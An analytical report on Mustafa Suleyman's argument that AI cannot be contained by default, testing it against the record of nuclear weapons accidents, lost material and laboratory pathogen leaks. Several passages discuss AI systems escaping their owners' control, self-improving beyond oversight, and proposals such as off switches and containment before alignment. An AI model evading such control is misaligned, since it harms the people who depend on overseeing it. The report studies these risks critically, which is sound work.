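# Nuclear accidents in Mustafa Suleyman's argument about containing AI

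## What Suleyman means by containment, and why nuclear weapons matter to it

Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), argue that powerful technologies spread and escape their makers' control. They expect artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) to be harder to control than any earlier technology. Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since few states have them and no one has used one in war since 1945. Suleyman replies that the nuclear record is worse than it looks, citing accidents, close calls and missing material. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on what he means by "containment", a word he uses in more than one way.

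Suleyman builds the technology he worries about. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to replicate human intelligence in software. He later became a vice president at Google, DeepMind's owner, and then co-founded and ran Inflection AI. In March 2024 he joined Microsoft to lead its consumer AI unit, which makes the assistant Copilot (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). His co-author, Bhaskar, is a writer and publisher based in Britain. They wrote the book in the first person, as Suleyman, and Suleyman has continued to defend its argument in essays and interviews, so people usually attribute the argument to him. In the first chapter he concedes that his background biases his view of how much all this matters. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), reviewing the book, liken him to the worried scientists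 who created the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945.

### The law of spread

Suleyman's argument starts from the historical claim that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and ends up everywhere. Suleyman and Bhaskar attribute this to demand and falling prices, each of which drives the other. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars by 1893, and about two billion combustion engines now run in everything from lawnmowers to container ships. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman 2024) adds the example of the printing press, noting that Europe had one press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later.

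These examples are all successes, and the word "foundational" makes the law hard to refute, since a technology that stayed rare would probably never be called foundational. In the 2024 essay Suleyman also drops the "almost". This makes nuclear weapons more important to his argument, because one real exception would be enough to refute the law as he states it.

In the glossary of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." The glossary defines the *containment problem* as technology's tendency to diffuse widely in waves and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. The book's website instead uses the phrase to mean "the task of maintaining control". The glossary's definition covers both spread and consequences, and a technology could cause problems in one respect without the other. An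 extract from chapter 3, which Rowe (2025) posted for the publisher in *From the Page*, is mostly about consequences. Suleyman writes there that the bomb's inventors could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car crash.

Suleyman's use of "containment" is easily confused with older ones. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) notes that containment was once American policy towards the Soviet Union, and that people now mostly hear the word in connection with nuclear power. In the 2024 essay, Suleyman keeps the breadth of the Cold War programme but not its aim of holding back a rival. He also rejects the idea of containment as sealing AI in a box, though he thinks a few things, such as rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens, do need to be sealed off.

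### Four features

Cars and printing presses spread too, so Suleyman needs a reason to think the new technologies will be worse. He gives four features.

- *Asymmetry*: a small actor can do damage out of all proportion to its size. In chapter 1 he recalls a seminar on benchtop DNA synthesizers, machines that print strands of DNA and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. The speaker concluded that a single person could probably kill a billion people.
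- *Hyper-evolution*: the technology improves at something like the pace of software. Sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and well under $1,000 by 2022.
- *Omni-use*: one tool serves many purposes, harmful ones included. In 2020 an AI system sifted 100 million molecules and turned up a new antibiotic, halicin. Nothing about a search of that kind restricts it to medicines.
- *Autonomy*: the system acts without a person approving each step. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played against copies of itself and found strategies that the best human players had missed for thousands of years.

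The examples are not equally strong evidence. The genome figures show a measured trend, but the figure of a billion deaths comes from a remark by one unnamed professor, which others in the room immediately disputed. Suleyman takes their reaction as a sign of denial. It may have been, but it was reasonable to raise the difficulty of creating such diseases and the possibility that suppliers could secure the hardware.

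A nuclear weapon scores low on most of this list. One bomb can destroy a city, which is asymmetry of a kind, but so far only states have built one. Designs change slowly, a warhead has very few uses, and it does not choose its own targets. Suleyman says a general technology will always be much harder to contain than a single-task technology in a tiny niche, and the bomb is close to the second kind.

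### The nuclear exception

In chapter 3, Suleyman explains why nuclear weapons spread so little. The nuclear powers deliberately kept other states from getting the bomb, a policy known as nonproliferation. It helped that the weapons are extremely complex and expensive to produce. He doesn't think either factor will apply to AI. Its costs are falling, and the governments that would have to agree on restraint are competing for the lead.

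He mentions other partial successes in the same chapter, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons. In his view, none of them is "containment proper", because each covers a specific technology and none has halted a whole wave of general-purpose technology. He can therefore argue that the bomb was a narrow, costly device under unusual political pressure, so we can learn little from its history about cheap, general tools.

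He goes further in the 2024 essay, concluding that nuclear weapons "have never been truly contained" and are "at best a very partial and uneasy exception" to the law of spread. He grants that states have used them only twice and that arsenals are well below their 1980s peak, but he points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the new states trying to build them, and a "hair-raising litany of accidents and close calls". Yet in chapter 3 of the book he had written that nuclear technology "remained contained". Boston, in a chapter-by-chapter summary also titled *The Coming Wave*, writes that nuclear weapons are among the most contained technologies in history, but that the problem remains unsolved because bad actors might still obtain or build one.

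These statements are compatible only if "contained" changes its meaning between them. It can cover at least three things:

- *Limits on spread*: keeping a technology in few hands. For nuclear weapons this is nonproliferation.
- *Accident prevention*: keeping those who hold a technology from setting it off or releasing it by mistake.
- *Custody*: knowing where dangerous objects and materials are, and keeping them from loss or theft.

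This report adds this division to sort the evidence; Suleyman and Bhaskar do not draw it. One of the three can easily fail without the others failing. An air force that loses a bomb at sea has failed at custody, but the number of nuclear states has not changed. A government might go decades without an accident while selling the technology to its neighbours. When Suleyman writes that nuclear technology "remained contained", he means limits on spread. When he writes that it never truly was, he relies mostly on accident prevention and custody, and the would-be nuclear states are his only example about spread.

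In Chapter 13, Suleyman describes a contained technology as one "whose modes of failure are known, managed, and mitigated", and asks readers to think of containment mainly as a set of guardrails. By that standard, a close call might even count in favour of containment, if someone had foreseen the fault and a safeguard caught it. This standard is much looser than being able to shut a technology down, and Suleyman switches between the two with little warning.

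### The argument in steps

Suleyman doesn't set the nuclear argument out as a list. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons are among the best-contained technologies in history.
2. They have still suffered accidents and losses.
3. AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons.
4. So AI will not stay contained by default.

The argument is that if control failed for nuclear weapons, the easier case, it will probably fail for AI, the harder one. This works only if "contained" means the same thing in every premise, and it isn't clear that it does. Premise 1 is most plausible as a claim about limiting spread, and premise 2 is about accident prevention and custody. The four features behind premise 3 are a mixture, since hyper-evolution and omni-use make a technology hard to restrict to a few holders, while autonomy makes it hard for even those holders to control.

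Suleyman may not need premise 2. If AI is cheap, useful and in demand, it will spread whether or not there have been nuclear accidents. In the 2024 essay, he uses the accidents to answer readers who think nuclear weapons are an exception to the trend. Answering that objection is easier than proving that AI will escape control, so the accidents might be enough evidence for the first but not the second.

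### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

Chapter 1 is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman puts both claims side by side at the end of chapter 1. They conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a judgment about present conditions. In chapter 13 he says that containing the wave is not possible "in our current world", and he gives the reasons in chapter 8: rivalry between great powers, a research culture of publishing everything, enormous profits, and ego.

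The second claim is closer to a demand. Suleyman expects catastrophe sooner or later without containment. Governments could try to prevent it by watching everyone all the time, but he regards that as a dystopia. Giving up new technology altogether would, he thinks, bring stagnation and perhaps collapse. That leaves what he calls the "narrow path" between openness and closure. He offers ten steps for staying on it, including research on technical safety and a reliable off switch, audits, licences for developers, and treaties. Another is to exploit choke points, such as advanced chips, which the United States put under export controls in October 2022. He values choke points mainly as a way to gain time.

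The problem with the "must" is that people can badly need something and still be unable to have it, and nothing in the ten steps shows that they would be enough. Suleyman more or less admits this when he calls the steps an outline plan, says that no one yet has the answers, and writes that he would like nothing more than to be wrong about how hard containment is. This is also why the conclusion in line 4 has to say "by default". He is predicting what happens if nobody makes an unusual effort. Nuclear nonproliferation was such an effort, and by his own account it did much to contain nuclear weapons.

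### What he has said since

The 2025 paperback has a new subtitle and an afterword but keeps the glossary definitions and both chapter titles. The larger change is in what Suleyman has written and said since he began building more powerful systems at Microsoft.

In November 2025 he announced a team there to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) explains "contain" as "secure and control". He pairs it with "align", which means making a system care enough about people not to harm them. Because such a system could keep improving itself, developers would have to do both "constantly, in perpetuity". He adds that he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how they could do this.

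So Suleyman remains as pessimistic as he was in 2023, but his main worry has changed. In the book, he worried mainly about a technology spreading uncontrolled through society. In the 2025 essay, he worries mostly that the owners of a particular system might fail to control it, although he still mentions "bad actors" and garage tinkerers. He has more or less dropped the goal of keeping AI in few hands. In the same essay, he invites engineers to join a company whose products could put its models in front of billions of users. In nuclear terms, his emphasis has shifted from limiting proliferation towards something closer to preventing accidents.

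His remedy is to build narrower systems. A superintelligence for medical diagnosis, for example, would pose "less severe" containment problems than one that can do anything. This fits what he said in the book about omni-use, though he also plans an AI companion for everyone, which doesn't sound especially narrow.

He has made some related commitments. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. In a Bloomberg interview in December 2025, reported by TelecomTalk, Suleyman said the company would abandon any system that threatened to "run away from us". In January 2026 he urged the industry to put containment before alignment, as LatestLY reported. The news report *Microsoft AI CEO* describes containment here as enforcing limits on a system and restricting its agency, which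 is much narrower than the book's mix of laws, treaties, audits and culture. These are an executive's promises about his own company, and Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* cites sceptics who doubt that they will survive commercial pressure.

His tone has not softened since. In September 2026 he called advanced AI a potential "new silicon species" that could increasingly compete with human abilities, according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026). Two months later Microsoft published his conversation with historian Yuval Noah Harari as The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). The two debated whether humanity can keep control of a superintelligence at all, according to Diamandis's *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (2026).

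## Nuclear accidents, near misses and missing material

Suleyman's claim that nuclear weapons "have never been truly contained" depends on what has gone wrong with them. In the 2024 essay, he names two cases: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the disappearance of nuclear material from a US government employee's car in 2017. Both are odd choices, because the crisis was mostly a deliberate confrontation between two governments and the material in the car was far from being a weapon. Other cases support the claim better, though some famous stories are less well supported than they sound.

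Some incidents are accidents in which a weapon burned, fell or came close to exploding. Others are false alarms, in which people or computers mistook something harmless for an attack. There are also losses of custody, both of whole weapons and of nuclear material.

### Goldsboro, 1961

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb could explode with the force of about four million tons of TNT. The plane was on airborne alert, the Air Force's practice of keeping armed bombers flying so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nuclear security nonprofit, the plane began to leak fuel after more than ten hours and came apart at 10,000 feet.

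Engineers from Sandia, the US laboratory that works on the arming and safety devices in nuclear weapons, wrote up both bombs the next month. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that gets US government documents declassified, has published two of their reports. Historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, draws on a later Sandia film and a 1987 safety review. For the bomb that came closest to exploding, the sequence went like this:

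1. A pin kept the bomb's power supply from starting. The crew could pull it from the cockpit with a cord, and it would come out only if it moved horizontally, which should have ruled out accidents. As the plane broke up, the weapons bay twisted and pulled the pin out.
2. The bomb fell from the bay. That pulled a cable free, and an electrical generator inside the bomb started to supply power.
3. Switches that respond to air pressure closed as the bomb lost height.
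4. The parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
5. The bomb hit the ground, where a switch in it closed on impact and sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not explode because one more switch, the arm/safe switch, was still at "safe". Moving it to "arm" required a 28-volt signal from the cockpit, which no one had sent.

The other bomb's parachute never opened, so it did not get as far through the sequence. According to the 1987 review, its conventional explosives went off when it hit the ground. Recovery crews never found its secondary, the part of a hydrogen bomb where fusion takes place, so Goldsboro is a case of missing material as well as an accident. Wellerstein points out that the secondary in this design held a significant amount of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. The government then acquired a legal right to stop anyone from digging there.

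In a 1969 memo reviewing the accident, Parker Jones, a safety official at Sandia, concluded that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He was correcting a popular account of the crash, which had overstated the size of the bomb, among other errors. Journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo while working on *Command and Control* (2013), his history of American nuclear weapons accidents.

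Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, reports Jones's finding that three of the bomb's four safety devices failed. This is accurate but a little misleading, because it suggests three separate failures. Most of the devices were designed to check that the bomb had left an aircraft and was falling, and they did. An engineer in the Sandia film remarks that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed". A bomb that falls from a disintegrating plane goes through nearly the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so the plane's breakup satisfied all of those checks, and only the arm/safe switch still depended on what the crew intended.

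That switch was not especially reliable either. The engineers in the film mention 30-odd incidents in which switches of this type had operated by accident. Estimating the odds of failure at Goldsboro would also require knowing how many such switches the Air Force had in service, and for how long, but the incidents are evidence that the last safeguard could have failed.

The danger at Goldsboro was that the bomb's own firing circuit would set off all the explosives around the core in the normal way. Sceptics often reply that it is very hard to set off a nuclear bomb by accident, but their objection applies to fires and falls. A nuclear explosion requires the explosives to go off almost simultaneously, and a fire or a fall will usually set off only one part of them, which scatters plutonium or uranium without a nuclear explosion. Engineers call a weapon "one-point safe" if setting off its explosives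 at a single point will not cause a nuclear explosion, and Wellerstein notes that some American designs might not have been. Other readers assumed that the Goldsboro bomb had no nuclear core, and Wellerstein thinks they were confusing it with a bomb that the Air Force lost near Savannah, Georgia, in 1958.

In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a meeting that in two crashes, one in North Carolina and one in Texas, only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. The Texas case looks like a weaker example of a near miss. Schlosser identifies it as a B-47 that caught fire on takeoff near Abilene, and says the explosives in its bomb detonated without a nuclear yield. Nothing in this description suggests that the bomb had gone through its arming sequence, as the one at Goldsboro did.

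### Accidents during maintenance

Crews also had accidents with stationary weapons. On December 5, 1964, technicians were checking the electronics of a Minuteman missile in a silo near Vale, South Dakota. They set off a small rocket near the missile's tip by repeatedly removing and replacing a fuse. The nose section, with a 1.2-megaton warhead inside, fell 75 feet to the silo floor.

Investigators found no reason to think that any of the warhead's electrical parts had operated. They worried more about the recovery. The Air Force was ready to lift the warhead out without outside advice until an official from one of the weapons laboratories told it to wait for people who knew the design. Engineers feared that static electricity from the crane could set something off, so they isolated the warhead and raised it in a nylon cargo net. The Sandia report on the accident, which the National Security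 Archive has also published, warned that a badly handled recovery might have left the warhead in a more dangerous state, or even led to a detonation.

This event was much less dramatic than Goldsboro and further from a nuclear explosion. It is more worrying in one respect, because it started with routine work on the ground and ending risky flights would not have prevented it.

### False alarms and the Cuban crisis

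In 1980, American warning computers indicated a Soviet missile attack. The radars showed nothing, and officers declared it a false alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the cause was a defective computer chip, which cost less than a dollar to replace.

The radars did not depend on the faulty chip, so the officers could check the warning independently. At Goldsboro, by contrast, the bomber's break-up defeated several safeguards at once. People usually tell the story of the chip to show that a trivial part nearly started a nuclear war, but the chip's price, though memorable, has little to do with how great the danger was.

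The greater danger was how little time anyone would have had for such checks. Bruce Blair (2014), in a review of Schlosser's book, blames launch-on-warning, the practice of preparing to fire missiles before the enemy's arrive. In principle, the United States could absorb a first strike and then respond. General Lee Butler, who commanded its strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, said that planners never accepted this in practice. They built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". In a crisis, he said, a president would have needed far more will to hold back than to authorize an attack. The outcome of a false alarm on a quiet day is therefore weak evidence of what the same alarm would have led to in a crisis.

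The closest thing to a test came during the Cuban missile crisis. In the popular version, American ships were dropping small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. In this account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, saved the world by refusing to agree.

Vadim Orlov, who was on B-59, confirmed in 2002 that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and he credited Arkhipov with preventing their use. But his account is milder than the legend. According to *Vasily Arkhipov* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he said that Savitsky lost his temper and then calmed down. In 2024 historian Sergey Radchenko argued that the evidence for Arkhipov's role relied on oral testimony. McNamara said in 2002 that war had been closer than he and his colleagues knew at the time, but he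 was in no position to know what had happened inside the submarine. A Soviet crew clearly had a nuclear torpedo available during a confrontation, and Washington misjudged the risk, but it is still uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing it.

Chatham House, a London research institute, published a study of near nuclear use in 2014. Its researchers separate accidents and errors that could have led directly to nuclear use from episodes in which a conflict could have escalated to it. The B-59 incident belongs in the second group, because it could have led to nuclear use without any malfunction on the submarine. The Cuban crisis as a whole belongs there too, which makes it an awkward example for Suleyman. Both governments knew where their missiles were and had chosen to put them there, so better switches or locks would have done little to reduce the danger.

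Some later incidents happened outside a crisis. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided while on patrol in the Atlantic. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. The missile was not nuclear, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive cites the episode as the kind of error that could spark a wider conflict.

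### Missing weapons and missing material

Suleyman's other example happened in San Antonio, Texas. In March 2017 two security experts from the Idaho National Laboratory drove there to collect dangerous nuclear material from a research lab. They brought radiation detectors and small samples of radioactive material to check that they were picking up the right items. They stopped at a hotel and left the detectors and samples on the back seat of their rented car. By morning someone had smashed the window and taken everything. The Center for Public Integrity's investigation *Plutonium is missing, but the government says nothing* (2018) made the details public more than a year after the theft.

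This failure of custody was embarrassing and fairly small. Making a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium, and these were samples for checking instruments. The thief may simply have wanted whatever was in the cases. The investigation's more serious complaint is about secrecy. The Center found that losses of civilian nuclear material usually become public, while the government keeps quiet when it loses the ingredients of nuclear weapons. If that is right, outsiders cannot tell whether the San Antonio theft was a rare lapse.

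The US military has lost whole nuclear weapons, and three are still missing, according to a BBC article that Hot Air (2022) reposted as *The lost nuclear bombs that no one can find*. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's post adds a B-47 that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two nuclear cores on board. These are failures of custody, but a bomb the US military cannot find is also hard for a thief to find. None of these cases shows that anyone else acquired a weapon.

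A better case for Suleyman is the flight from Minot in 2007. The US Air Force meant to move cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, but mistakenly loaded six with nuclear warheads. The pilots did not know what they were carrying, and no one at Barksdale was expecting nuclear weapons. The weapons sat unguarded on the tarmac overnight until a maintenance crew noticed them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that by then they had been missing for a day and a half without anyone in the Air Force realizing. A former head of US strategic forces, who had worked with nuclear weapons since 1966, said he knew of no more disturbing incident.

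Nothing exploded and no one stole anything, but several groups of people each failed to make a simple check. This happened about sixteen years after the Cold War ended, in a system with decades of practice. The Air Force replaced much of its leadership afterwards. Physical security has sometimes failed too, not just record-keeping. In 2014 it emerged that anti-nuclear activists had easily got through the perimeter of Volkel, a Dutch air base with a NATO nuclear weapons depot.

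### How many accidents?

The US military officially counts 32 "Broken Arrows", its term for serious accidents involving nuclear weapons, including their loss. The count covers only 1950 to 1980, though people often quote it as if it applied to the whole nuclear age.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser argues that the list contains inaccuracies and leaves out key events even from those years. Part of the problem is that the categories are loose. The missiles from Minot, for example, were neither lost nor stolen in the ordinary sense, but no one could account for them for a day and a half.

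In *Command and Control*, Schlosser also reports a much larger count from inside the government, a Sandia study that found at least 1,200 nuclear weapons had been involved in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and 1968. The study counted weapons rather than events, so one crash could add several to the total, and it included incidents as well as accidents. The figure therefore does not mean that the Pentagon left more than a thousand accidents off its list, or that there were 1,200 accidents like the one at Goldsboro.

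Independent researchers have found smaller gaps as well. Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes how Sam Black, then at the Stimson Center in Washington, updated existing lists of accidents. He added a 1959 fire on a fighter plane in the Pacific and found a reference to a 1956 bomber accident in a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to Wellerstein, the Air Force eventually stopped telling even Sandia's engineers about every accident, although they had security clearances and were trying to make the weapons safer.

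Britain has a similar dispute. In 2003, after a six-year campaign by The Guardian, the Ministry of Defence published a list of 27 incidents. The ministry has never published another, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Nuclear accidents*. *Playing With Fire* (2017), a report by the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group critical of nuclear weapons, counted 110 over the 65 years of the British programme, including near misses and "dangerous occurrences" as well as accidents. There is no central record to check these counts against, and the records from before 1960 are especially patchy.

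Much less evidence is public about accidents in most other nuclear states. "We mostly know about the American cases," Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, told the BBC. The United States has published far more, so it looks worse by comparison than it should. McNamara suspected in 1963 that the Soviets were spending less than the Americans on preventing accidental launches, but he was guessing. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that this secrecy weakens any claim that nuclear deterrence is safe.

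So Suleyman has good grounds for calling nuclear accidents underreported. The totals support his argument less than they appear to, because they combine dropped equipment with near-detonations, and there is no published count of how often a weapon came as close to detonating as the one at Goldsboro.

### What changed afterwards

The United States learned slowly from its accidents. In October 1961 Sandia's safety staff recommended a two-man rule, under which no one could be alone with a nuclear weapon, and coded controls to prevent unauthorized use. The controls became known as Permissive Action Links. Goldsboro was only part of the reason for these measures. The military was also sending more weapons overseas and preparing to train allied forces to use them, and Sandia worried that someone might set one off deliberately.

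Another change addressed the North Carolina near miss more directly. Safety experts thought it was "too easy to arm a bomb" from the cockpit, so they added a separate switch for a second crew member to operate. Then in 1968, after B-52s had crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard in Spain and Greenland, the Air Force ended airborne alert. This probably did more than any device to prevent another accident like Goldsboro, because bombers no longer routinely flew with nuclear weapons aboard. The 2007 crew broke this practice without knowing it.

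Engineers also designed devices that would complete the arming circuit only when they sensed the conditions of a real launch. When Sandia staff presented these to the military as "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

William Stevens, a former Sandia official, tells that story in a history of the laboratory's safety work, and much of the history describes this kind of resistance. In 1974 Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler signed a letter arguing that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and needed to be changed or retired. According to Stevens, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Sandia staff began showing officials a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, which made some of them furious. One missile warhead carried by B-52s still worried the laboratory in the late 1980s. Senior officials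 dodged questions about it until Congress and the *Washington Post* took an interest. At the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned crews from loading it on alert bombers in peacetime.

The military had a real conflict to manage, so bureaucratic pride alone does not explain all this. According to Schlosser, a nuclear state wants its weapons to work whenever their use is ordered and never to go off otherwise, and a measure that serves one aim can harm the other. The Navy was willing to have commanders on some ships hold back a physical component that a weapon needed to fire, but it considered the same precaution "intolerable" for missiles on submarines because it would have slowed their launch.

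UNIDIR's paper argues that better management can lower the risk but not eliminate it, because organizations have competing aims, people make mistakes, and complex systems sometimes fail in ways that even their designers do not understand. Stevens, who worked inside the programme, came to much the same view, writing that the risk of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Wellerstein nonetheless judges today's American weapons much safer than the Mark 39, while Schlosser, following the experts he interviewed, remains uneasy about several systems still in service.

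## Leaks from high-security laboratories

Governments build nuclear weapons to do harm, but most people who handle dangerous materials in laboratories are trying to prevent disease. In chapter 10 of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that some harms "come from the best of intentions", and that pathogens escape "time and again" from laboratories whose rules should contain them. They also argue more broadly that a technology's failures get worse as it becomes more powerful and widespread.

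Laboratories grade their precautions by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4. Most biomedical research takes place at BSL-1 or BSL-2. According to Williams, Lewis and colleagues in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, BSL-4 is for pathogens that cause life-threatening disease and have little or no treatment or vaccine. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe BSL-4 laboratories as the most secure, then give three examples of leaks: the "Russian flu" of 1977, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease from a British research site in 2007, and several escapes of the SARS virus. Only one SARS infection, in Taiwan, was definitely a BSL-4 failure, though the British case comes close. The examples can all read like BSL-4 failures because they directly follow the description of that level.

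### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

The SARS escapes are Suleyman's best evidence. The natural outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease, ended in mid-2003. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) count six laboratory escapes over the following year: one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in Beijing.

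The Singapore patient was a graduate student who was studying West Nile virus, not SARS, in August 2003. Investigators found that the SARS virus had contaminated the student's samples. They also found poor records, defective equipment, problems with the air filters and too little training in BSL-3 procedures. The student exposed 84 people at home, at work, in hospital and elsewhere, but none of them caught the disease.

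The Taipei case happened that December at a military research institute. A scientist working with the virus noticed a leaking waste bag and, in a hurry to travel, disinfected the spill badly and without proper protective equipment. The scientist then flew to a conference in Singapore. Investigators from the World Health Organization (WHO) found that staff worked 12- to 14-hour shifts and had no procedure for reporting incidents. Reported numbers of quarantined contacts range from 74 to 95, and Dhawan and colleagues mention no further infections.

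Worse leaks occurred in Beijing, where two students at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS in February 2004, apparently because one of them had failed to kill the virus in a sample and contaminated an electron microscope room. Neither passed it on. In March a third student from the same department was hospitalized with pneumonia. She did not work with SARS or in a BSL-3 laboratory, and no one has established how she caught the virus. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. A fourth researcher caught the virus separately in April, bringing the total to eleven cases. Officially, 747 people went into quarantine.

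A biosafety level covers a particular room and the procedures inside it. In Beijing, the virus seems to have left the secure area in material that staff thought they had inactivated, using a solution the health ministry had not approved, and the BSL-3 precautions made no difference after that. Investigators of these leaks repeatedly found that people had ignored the rules or never properly learned them, so it is hard to call any of the cases a failure of strict rules alone. Suleyman could fairly reply that any set of rules has to work even when the people following it are tired and hurried.

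### The pipe at Pirbright

On August 3, 2007, Britain found foot-and-mouth disease on a cattle farm in Surrey after six years without a case. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads so easily among livestock that an outbreak in 2001 had cost the economy about $16 billion. Suspicion fell on nearby Pirbright, the only site in the country allowed to store the virus. The government's Institute for Animal Health shared the site with Merial, a vaccine maker. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere. Merial was growing it in very large quantities, while the institute used tiny amounts.

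Britain's workplace safety regulator published its findings five weeks later, announcing them in the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). The likely sequence was as follows:

1. Live virus entered the drains in Merial's waste water. Merial had treated the waste once, as its rules required, and was sending it to the institute's plant for final treatment.
2. The underground pipe between the two leaked, and the virus got into the soil.
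3. Floods in July brought it to the surface, according to Process Engineering's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*.
4. Construction vehicles parked on the site picked up contaminated mud on their tyres and carried it onto roads near the farms.

Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) notes that the inspectors could not say for certain which laboratory was responsible. They had much less doubt about the site, and the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills also states that the outbreak "almost certainly" began there.

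The foot-and-mouth leak is a better example than SARS of rules failing even when people follow them. Merial carried out the required treatment, and the system still depended on a broken pipe. But people at the site had long known about the damaged drains and had not repaired them. The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* reports that Brian Spratt, who led a separate review, condemned "complacent" inspection and record-keeping.

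The virus infected 278 animals on eight premises, and officials culled 1,578. Officials decided too early that the outbreak was over and eased their checks on farms, and the disease reappeared in mid-September. Suleyman and Bhaskar put the cost at £147 million, Williams and colleagues at £47 million, and Dhawan and colleagues at £200 million. The first two figures differ by exactly £100 million, so the lower one may leave out some category of loss, such as farmers' costs.

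Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the Pirbright Institute "includes BSL-4 labs", which is slightly misleading here. The virus was in category 4 of a British scale that ranks animal pathogens by their danger to livestock. The precautions were meant to be very strict, but the virus was very different from the human pathogens that BSL-4 laboratories are built to hold.

### What happened in 1977

The 1977 flu is the only one of the three that spread worldwide, and its origin is the least certain. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from the human population in 1957. In May 1977 it turned up in northeast China, then in the Soviet Union and soon almost everywhere. It mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, who had little or no immunity to it. No one has a reliable count of infections. Rozo and Gronvall's *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes an outbreak at the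 US Air Force Academy in which 3,280 cadets, 76 percent of the total, fell ill within nine days. But the illness was mild and killed slightly fewer people per 100,000 than ordinary seasonal flu.

The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Flu viruses mutate as they spread, so one that had been infecting people or animals for 27 years would have changed much more. Most researchers conclude that this one had been in a freezer.

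They disagree about how it got out. It may have escaped through a laboratory lapse, or researchers may have given it to people on purpose, either as a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough or in a challenge study, which exposes volunteers to a virus to test whether a vaccine protects them. The timing suggests vaccine work. In 1976 a different H1N1 virus, a swine flu, infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and governments feared a pandemic. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, a WHO meeting that April urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from the new strain, because several investigators outside Western Europe reportedly planned to develop them.

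Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is the more plausible explanation. Many samples of the 1977 virus could not grow at higher temperatures, which is typical of viruses that scientists have deliberately weakened. The flu also appeared in three parts of northern China at almost the same time, which would be odd for a single laboratory accident. Soviet researchers had tested live flu vaccines on almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973. The most direct evidence comes from the Chinese virologist C. M. Chu, who told a colleague that the virus came from vaccine trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. This is only hearsay, but Chu had directed the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and was in a position to know.

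The WHO ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but only after Soviet and Chinese laboratories told it they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. The laboratories had obvious reasons to say so. Koblentz (2024), testifying to the US Senate, also thought the likely cause was a vaccine or challenge trial, while *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* leaves both explanations open.

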